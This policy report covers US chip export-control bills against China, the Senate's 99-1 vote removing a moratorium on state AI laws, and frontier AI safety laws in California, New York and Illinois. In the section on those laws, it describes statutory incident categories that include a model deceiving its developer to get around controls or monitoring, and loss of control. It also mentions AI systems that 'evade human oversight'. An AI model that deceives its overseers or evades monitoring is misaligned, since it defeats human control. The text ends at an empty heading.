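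Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump assured it that Huang posed no risk to national security. Huang testified as chief executive to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer that it thought would divert them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), but conceded under questioning that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

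Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, approved the addition of the three bills shortly before the hearing began. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. According to Faisal, his was the last approval leaders needed.

Most of the support came before the inquiry. The committee votes were in January and March, and the Senate's defence bill included AI OVERWATCH four months before Huang resigned. Prosecutors had also been bringing chip-smuggling cases since at least the autumn of 2025. The inquiry probably mattered most at the end, when it made it hard for a committee chairman to side with Nvidia on national television.

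The sponsors also made concessions. The House committee's version of AI OVERWATCH banned Blackwell sales for two years, while the December version bans them for at least 18 months. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but now these companies would need American permission to do so.

### Where the defence bill and the president stand

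Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, though Bloomberg reported it could come within days. Both chambers must still pass it, and GAIN failed at this stage a year earlier. The 2026 bills are in a stronger position because the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committee chairmen have agreed to them, but someone could still weaken or remove a provision before the text comes out.

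As with any defence bill, the final vote will be weak evidence of support for particular provisions. In July the House passed its version by only 216 to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Many Democrats who support chip controls must have voted against it for other reasons.

Trump has not clearly said whether he supports the three bills. On 29 November his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government would tighten controls if it found that chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). Hassett also promised stricter procedures for sales of the next generation of chips. After the hearing, a White House spokesperson told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators, "not Chinese shell companies". These statements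 are consistent both with signing the bills and with leaving the decisions to the president.

A veto would be risky because it would stop the whole defence bill and Congress might override it. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described many Republicans as ready to back tighter controls, possibly with a veto-proof majority. The Remote Access Security Act won 94% of the vote, far above the two-thirds needed for an override. But Republican leaders had helped bring that bill to the floor, and some of the members who voted for it would change sides if Trump asked them to.

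If the bills were dropped from the package, they would have a powerful backer in the next Congress. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, supports all three, and Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the committee, expects her to be chairman. He predicted that she and several of the committee's Republicans would keep pursuing Nvidia even if other Republicans lost interest under pressure from Trump.

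### What each camp wants from the controls

National-security hawks support the limits for military advantage. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026) that Congress must make sure advanced chips don't support China's "military modernization or surveillance state". Cotton adds that China gets American computing power through both smuggling and remote access, so one bill on its own would leave gaps.

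Warren agrees about the military danger but puts more blame on corporate power. She told the hearing that Huang had spent years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and that the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In September she argued that Congress should set the rules in law, so that technology executives couldn't bargain them away in talks with China.

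Scott used similar language, telling Huang that "profit will never come before patriotism" in a speech that also praised innovators, risk-takers and the free market. National security gives a pro-business Republican a reason to restrict a large company without supporting more regulation of companies in general. That is probably a large part of why these bills attract members who would resist other AI rules.

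Democrats also use the issue against Trump. Schumer said in September that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". On remote access, the two parties voted together in the House but disagreed about who was to blame. In the debate, the Democrat Gabe Amo of Rhode Island accused Trump of auctioning chips to the highest bidder and criticised him for rescinding a Biden rule that had limited remote access. Republicans talked about the Chinese Communist Party and barely mentioned the administration.

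The pro-technology right mostly opposes limits on chip exports, in keeping with its general dislike of restraint. The populist right is divided, with Banks and Loomer disagreeing about the limits while both claim to be defending Trump's agenda.

AI safety advocates have a separate reason to want the controls. If Chinese developers fall further behind, American ones may feel less pressure to release models before they understand them, and there may be more time for safety research. This argument has played little part in the congressional debate. Before the vote on AI OVERWATCH, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, gave Republicans on the committee a fact sheet. According to Axios, its points were that China had admitted it couldn't beat the United States without better chips and that the bill would speed up exports to allies. A Republican could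 find these points persuasive without accepting any claim about the dangers of AI itself.

### The case against the controls

The simplest objection is that American companies lose sales. Nvidia's loss is currently modest. It has stopped selling the H200 in China, but those sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, though it has told investors not to expect any revenue from the country. ASML has more at stake, since it expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. The Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act on its behalf.

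Nvidia's larger worry is future competition. Huang argues that a ban would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese competitors, whose chips can already do much of what Nvidia's can, and give them the revenue to improve faster. He testified that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. A related argument is that continued sales keep China dependent on American suppliers, giving Washington influence it would lose if Chinese companies switched to domestic chips.

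Weak demand for the H200 weakens this argument. Nvidia has said that the licences granted in May generated little interest. If Chinese companies don't want the chips they may legally buy, selling those chips can't create much dependence. The companies may be waiting for better chips, using smuggled ones, or already turning to domestic suppliers. Huang could reply that he would need permission to sell something more attractive, but a more advanced chip would also bring more of the military benefit that worries Congress. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called his position on selling older chips "totally unacceptable".

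The argument about substitution is harder to dismiss, because a country that can't buy foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, even if that is expensive at first. Supporters' best answer is the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment, since Chinese companies need advanced machines to make advanced chips in large numbers. Without those limits, a ban on chips could help build up the Chinese industry that Huang warns about. But the limits work only if the Netherlands and Japan cooperate, and the threat to impose American rules on their companies may make them less willing.

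In their September letter, the industry's trade groups raised a different problem, trust. They wrote that location checks could convince foreign customers that the US government controls the products they buy, and that "merely creating the impression" of such control would do harm. This is a reasonable concern about buyers in third countries, who have other reasons to worry about depending on Washington. But Nvidia has since weakened the argument by developing Fleet Intelligence, its own software for verifying the location of chips. On 30 November, the company announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. Huang admitted that not every customer or country would accept it.

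Some conservatives object both to the chip provisions and to passing them as part of the defence bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argues that Congress should leave them out of the bill because they would harm the American chip industry. Must-pass bills let Congress adopt complicated rules with little separate debate, but a House committee had voted in public on two of the three chip bills.

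The evidence so far supports stopping smuggling more strongly than it supports the full package. Even Huang accepts that diversion happens and says no company can stop it alone. It is much less certain whether an 18-month ban would slow China more than it would encourage Chinese chipmakers, and the recorded votes can't resolve that question.

### Does winning a race count as safety?

The controls at least partly fit the definition of AI safety policy because they are meant to keep hostile governments from causing serious harm with AI. Supporters have also mentioned dangers that AI safety advocates worry about. In the House debate, Michael Baumgartner, a Washington State Republican, said foreign adversaries might use rented American chips to train AI models that enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks and "systems that evade human oversight." If such systems are dangerous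 no matter who builds them, that is also a reason to regulate American developers, but nobody in the debate drew that conclusion.

Most supporters talked about a race. Scott told the hearing that neither losing it nor sitting it out was an option. Huang also said that America must win, but he used that goal to argue for selling American technology around the world. So we can't infer someone's view of export controls from their belief in the race, let alone their view of safety tests or limits on development. Warren, who wants to rein in AI development at home, told the committee that people should oppose arming China's military whatever they think of AI regulation in general. She separated the two questions so that Republicans could agree with her on the first.

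The controls may not slow AI development overall, either. Nvidia can sell American developers the chips it can't sell in China, and the White House and the GAIN AI Act's supporters treated that as the goal. American companies would then have more computing power and Chinese companies would have less. The American companies could use any lead this gave them to proceed carefully, though none of these bills would require that, or they could use the extra computing power to build more powerful systems sooner.

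Location checks have the strongest case as a broader safety measure. If governments ever agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, inspectors would need to know where the chips were, and a system built to catch smugglers could help them.

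## Why did 99 senators vote to let states keep regulating AI?

Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a federal ban on state AI laws partly because the ban was already defeated. A compromise meant to secure enough Republican votes fell apart the night before, and the ban's sponsor then urged the Senate to remove it. Probably closer to 50 senators firmly opposed the ban. As with the chip bills, the main dispute was among Republicans. Those who opposed the ban joined Democrats, unions, parents and songwriters, often to protect different state laws.

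### From an outright ban to a condition on broadband money

The House passed the ban on 22 May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a broad term that could include software for screening job applicants. A late change exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The bill passed 215 to 214, largely on party lines, but members were voting on the whole package, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought about AI.

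Senate Republicans wanted to pass the package by budget reconciliation, so the ban needed a direct effect on the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal money. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that his text offered $500 million for AI infrastructure, through an existing broadband programme, only to states that paused their AI rules. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

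Cruz presented the money as optional. But Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that one clause let the Commerce Department take back grants from any state that broke the pause. The clause covered the $42.45 billion that the programme had already committed as well as the new $500 million. A state that took some of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its older and much larger grant. Bullock and Arnold also thought private companies could probably sue states to stop them enforcing AI laws.

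Cruz denied that the older money was in danger. But there was about 85 times as much of it as new money, so a state could reasonably worry even if it thought he was probably right. Axios reported that the risk to these popular grants also bothered some Republicans.

### What the opponents wanted to protect

State officials from both parties objected early. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, and 260 state legislators did so in June. The legislators came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent (MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*). On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision from a bill they otherwise praised.

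Republican governors (2025) wrote that taking away a state's right to regulate AI, without a proper public debate, was "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". They made the federalism argument that states should be free to protect their own residents, and that Congress can learn from what states try. The laws they cited were modest ones. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people and protected residents' likenesses, and Utah required companies to disclose when someone was talking to an AI. The governors did not mention catastrophic risks or the broadband money.

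Arguments about children's safety had the most emotional force. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote in a letter that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (quoted in Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Texas state senator Angela Paxton warned that it would stop Texas from enforcing its new protections against AI-generated child pornography.

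Performers had their own law to defend, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. It passed in 2024 with support from Nashville's music industry. The law made the moratorium a local issue for Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had also worked for years on children's online safety.

Democrats and their allies had a longer list of concerns. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The American Civil Liberties Union worried about discrimination in housing, credit and employment, and the longshore workers' union about automation in ports. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, leading think tanks of the right and the left, both opposed the provision, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation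 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, issued by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats.

No state had yet enacted a law on frontier models, so AI safety advocates had little existing law to protect. But New York's legislature had just passed a bill, and California's was on its way to passing one. The House version would have made both unenforceable until 2035. In public, the advocates often relied on other people's arguments. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied Congress on states' rights and consumer protection. The Alliance for Secure AI was more direct, planning advertisements for conservative audiences that highlighted past warnings about AI "going rogue" from Republicans, including Cruz.

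### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

Cruz insisted the ELVIS Act was safe because his text exempted laws "of general applicability", meaning laws that don't single out AI. Blackburn was not convinced. She had herself proposed a two-year pause, which Cruz dismissed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

On the last weekend of June they agreed on a five-year moratorium, with exemptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a condition quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*.

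That condition ruined the deal. The Institute for Law & AI argued that a law like the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court would probably find its burden on AI disproportionate. The exemption would then fail to protect the law Blackburn had negotiated it for. More than 130 organisations made the same point about children's safety laws, which states had written to deal with new technology. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis described the loophole as "semi-truck sized". Their objection appears beside those of the ACLU and the AFL-CIO in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

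Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She explained that the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). On the night of 30 June she joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsored the amendment.

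### How many senators really agreed?

Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m., the vote began five minutes later, and the amendment had passed by 4:24. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's log (2025), and he also voted against the whole package later that day.

Cruz had suggested a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a roll call. Cruz admitted that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (The Hill, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). Once the provision was certain to fail, a Republican who liked it had little to gain by voting against their own state's governor and attorney general. That probably explains many of the 99 votes, including Cruz's.

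Before the deal, The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the most ardent Republican critics. By a rough count, those four, Collins and all 47 Democrats gave the amendment 52 firm votes. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, it would have had 51, and losing one more would have produced a tie, which defeats an amendment. Cruz claimed on the floor that the compromise "would have passed easily", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). It might well have passed, though probably not easily.

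After the Senate, the final bill would have needed the House's approval. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the House members refusing to support a final bill that contained the AI language. The House had passed the package by one vote, so a few such members could have stopped it.

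The roll call meets the definition of a cross-party floor vote and stands out from the others that night. The next three recorded votes, on energy credits and related subjects, were 47–53, 48–52 and 49–51. But the AI vote kept existing law in place and required nothing new of any AI company. Some who wanted the provision removed would also accept preemption on other terms. Blackburn wrote a week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), that states should act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" of the kind she was sponsoring. So the firmest agreement was that Congress should not remove state protections without offering any of its own. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll took a similar view.

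### The case for one national rule

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains a frontier model once, sells it everywhere, and can't easily build a separate version for California. If California regulates how companies train models, it also regulates them for people in Texas and Ohio, who never voted for its legislature. Federalism can therefore support preemption as well as oppose it. The Financial Express' *House Republicans include a 10 year ban on US states regulating* reports that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the constitutional version of this argument, saying that AI doesn't stop at state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress authority over interstate commerce.

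Supporters of the pause also pointed to the cost of complying with different state laws. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". A large company can hire lawyers for each state, but a start-up may not be able to. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, both argued that small businesses would suffer most. Their statements are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection from Cruz's side. In the same collection, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues that AI needs regulation, but that a pause would give the country the best chance of making it consistent and evidence-based.

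Supporters also said that conflicting state rules would slow American companies in the race with China. For the most extreme risks, there is a good case that the federal government should be in charge, because it has the classified knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons that testers need, and few states could build comparable expertise.

Whether state AI laws burden start-ups depends on the law. Colorado's AI Act covers many ordinary uses of AI and could burden small firms. The later laws on frontier AI put their main duties on companies with very large revenues, so they pose little threat to start-ups.

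Different state rules are also less of a problem when a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Moreno could answer that this proves his point, since the strictest state would then set the rule for everyone. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether Congress has its own rule to replace it.

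In 2025, Congress had no national AI rules to replace the state laws that the moratorium would have blocked. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", Blackburn told the Senate, listing privacy and likeness bills that had not passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who used to work at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. A moratorium might have made federal rules less likely, because companies no longer facing state laws would have had less reason to ask Congress for a national law.

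The case for a national rule is strong where states regulate model development, and much weaker where they regulate how people use AI within their borders. But that case supports passing a federal law, and the moratorium would have removed the state rules first and left the federal ones for later.

### Preemption after the vote

Preemption had been a top priority for Microsoft, Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Within days of the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on it, Inside Privacy reported.

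In November 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to attach one to the annual defence bill. This time Trump openly demanded it, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to oppose it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, told Fox News that the idea was "controversial" and that the White House was looking for a version that "preserves states' rights". Congress left the moratorium out of the final bill.

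Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some of the broadband money of states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. This brought back Cruz's financial pressure without a vote in Congress. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The privacy group EPIC has fought each federal attempt since then on the ground that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026, the White House used its national framework to ask Congress to preempt state laws.

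The next serious proposal was the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and only for three years. States could still regulate how companies offer AI products and how people use them. In exchange, the draft would impose federal safety duties on large developers, which the 2025 moratorium did not.

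For the most part, this clause would override the state laws that matter most to AI safety advocates and leave alone the ones that brought Blackburn, the songwriters and many of the governors into the 2025 coalition. The most exposed would be the new frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The clause would probably spare the ELVIS Act, bans on deepfakes and most rules about what chatbots may do with children, though a chatbot law could be at risk if it required a company to change how it trains or designs a model before release.

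Those advocates objected immediately. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. A year earlier, he had said there was "room for a debate" about preempting some state laws as part of a federal framework, which is roughly what the draft proposed. His group had more to lose by then, because California and New York had enacted frontier laws and Illinois was about to. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but thought it protected people too little to justify the authority it took from the states.

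State legislators organised again in June, when 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the clause (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. A year earlier, 260 legislators from every state had signed. The difference could reflect the narrower clause or how much time the organisers had.

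By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating a new bill with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws and give the federal government new powers over dangerous models. The negotiators had not published the text, so it was unclear whether the override would cover only laws on model development or also child safety and consumer laws. Klobuchar's involvement shows that a Democrat who voted with the 99 could still consider preempting state laws if the bill included strong enough federal rules.

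The three leading federal bills of late 2026 would set a national minimum that states could exceed, which avoids the fight that defeated the moratorium. But AI companies would gain much less from such a law, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate after January, and some of those Republicans may want preemption in return.

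## How did three states pass incident reporting and safety disclosure laws?

California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws for frontier AI by requiring much less than the first attempt, California's SB 1047. That bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The three later laws require large developers to publish their safety plans and report certain serious incidents, but they don't set a safety standard that models must meet.

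Democrats control all three legislatures and did not need Republican votes, but most Republicans in the New York Senate and in both Illinois chambers voted yes. In California, Republican senators voted unanimously for an early version, but a large majority of them probably voted against the final one. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

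### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, a new state board would have written further rules, and operators of computing clusters would have had to check whether their customers meant to train models covered by the bill. Penalties would have gone up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

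The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024 and approved the amended version by 30 to 9 in August, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill was not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. He then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

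Wiener based SB 53 on that report. He left out the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the state board and the customer checks. But he still covered only the largest models, which was the feature Newsom had criticised first, and the bill's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bigger change was in how much the bill required of those developers.

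Amendments in September 2025 weakened the bill further in its last weeks. They removed the yearly audits that the July version would have required starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and ended whistleblower protection for contractors. They also let developers send their risk assessments for internal use of models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. According to the committee's analysis, these changes were meant to answer the bill's opponents.

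### What the laws require

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It was tougher than SB 53, with penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that used much of the California text but kept some of New York's provisions, including faster incident reporting. Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final act had lower fines than the original bill and no whistleblower protection.

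Illinois copied the same template in SB 315 and added audits, so the core duties are nearly identical in all three states. A large developer must publish a plan that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. It may not make materially false statements about any of this.

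The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards in a written plan, and the law requires it to follow that plan. It can change the plan, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
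| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
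- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
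- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last category covers a near miss. For AI safety advocates it may be the most valuable of the four, because the state could learn about a dangerous model before anyone gets hurt. But this works only if the developer notices the deception and concludes that it raises the risk.

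### A stolen model

None of the three laws would require a large developer to report that an intruder had copied the weights of its best model if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt. Model theft is a standard example of what incident reporting is for, but the laws' definition of a critical safety incident covers only a theft that results in death or bodily injury. Read literally, the 24-hour rule wouldn't require a report either, because it applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk, and the theft is not yet a critical safety incident.

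*SB 53* (2025), the earlier of two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the July 2025 version of the bill made any unauthorised access to a model's weights reportable. The September amendments narrowed this to access that results in death or injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same wording, so a late concession in California now limits all three laws.

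Now suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The developer learns of this at nine o'clock on a Monday morning. It must report to New York and Illinois by nine on Thursday morning, and to California within 15 days of the discovery. If the attack is still going on and other patients are in danger, each of the three laws requires the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority by nine on Tuesday morning.

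Even then, its lawyers might argue that the death resulted from the attack, not the theft. The statutes don't specify how direct the link must be.

The public would probably not hear about the incident from the state. All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and the agencies publish only an annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

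A smaller developer that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers. If a large developer had ignored its published plan for protecting the weights, the state's attorney general could sue it for that, even though the original theft was not reportable.

### How the parties voted

Most official vote totals do not separate the parties, but the number of seats each party held limits how the votes could have split. When 52 Illinois senators vote yes and only 40 senators are Democrats, at least 12 of the yes votes must come from Republicans.

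| Vote | Result | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Senate, 28 May 2025 | 37–0 | All 10 in favour |
| SB 53, California Assembly, 12 September 2025 | 59–7 | Unclear; 14 members of both parties did not vote |
| SB 53, California Senate, 13 September 2025 | 29–8 | Probably 8 of 10 against |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | At least 17 of 22 in favour |
| RAISE Act, New York Assembly, June 2025 | 119–22 | At least 16 of 47 in favour |
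| SB 315, Illinois Senate, 21 May 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 of 19 in favour, 5 against |
| SB 315, Illinois House, 27 May 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 of 40 in favour |

The May vote in California is the easiest to break down by party because the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) names everyone who took part. All ten Republican senators voted yes, and the three members who did not vote were Democrats. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records eight no votes in September. If all eight were Republican, which is likely because Democrats sponsored the bill, at most two of the ten Republicans still supported it.

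All five Illinois senators who voted no were Republicans, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Both Illinois votes and the New York Senate vote meet the definition of a cross-party floor vote, but the New York Assembly vote may not. If all 22 no votes in the Assembly came from Republicans, between 16 and 25 other Republicans voted yes, so the party split roughly in half.

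### Why Republicans split differently

California's bill changed between the two Senate votes. The version that passed 37–0 protected whistleblowers and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener did not add the requirements for safety plans and incident reports until July. So the unanimous vote is not evidence that Republicans supported those requirements, which the full Senate first considered in September.

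The committee votes fit this explanation only partly. Nobody voted against the bill in the Assembly privacy committee in July, when it already included the disclosure duties, though five members did not vote. One member voted no in late August and one in September. Opposition grew while Wiener was weakening the bill, which would be strange if members were reacting only to its contents.

Business opposition is probably part of the answer. In September the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. Its supporters were mostly unions, AI safety groups, child-safety organisations and technology critics. A few, such as the Parents Television and Media Council, came from the right. A pro-business Republican would usually give more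 weight to the Chamber's position.

The strictness of the bills doesn't explain the pattern across the states either. The New York Senate voted 58 to 1 for the RAISE Act when its penalties were ten times California's and its reporting deadline was 72 hours. FastDemocracy's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* (2026) lists a 19–0 vote for the weaker rewrite, apparently in committee, with yes votes from Robert Ortt, the Senate's Republican leader, and six other Republicans.

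Illinois has the best-documented case of Republicans changing their minds. SB 315 was a placeholder until 11 May 2026, when its sponsor, the Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, filed the text on AI. At a hearing two days later, John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that the audit clause was so vague that his next-door neighbour could qualify as an auditor. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that later amendments specified who could carry out an audit, what it had to include and how auditors must protect company secrets. They also delayed a key deadline from 2027 to 2028. Senate Republicans helped shape the amendments, along with Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI.

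Curran's question was about how to write the audit clause, and his party helped rewrite it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records him becoming a co-sponsor on 27 May, the same day as Tony McCombie, the House Republican leader. Eleven Republicans eventually co-sponsored the bill. After Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) described it approvingly as a set of "clear safeguards".

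Illinois also voted last. By then large developers were already following California's law and preparing for New York's, and both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315. Opponents had less to warn about, since another state with almost the same rules would change little for the biggest companies. Because Illinois had all these advantages at once, three states are too few to tell which mattered most. California had removed its audit requirement to satisfy opponents, but the Illinois votes show that Republicans will support one when they help write it.

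Republicans also risked little by voting yes. Democrats could have passed all three laws alone, so Republican votes did not decide the outcome, and President Trump had little reason to pressure anyone.

### Republican bills in other states

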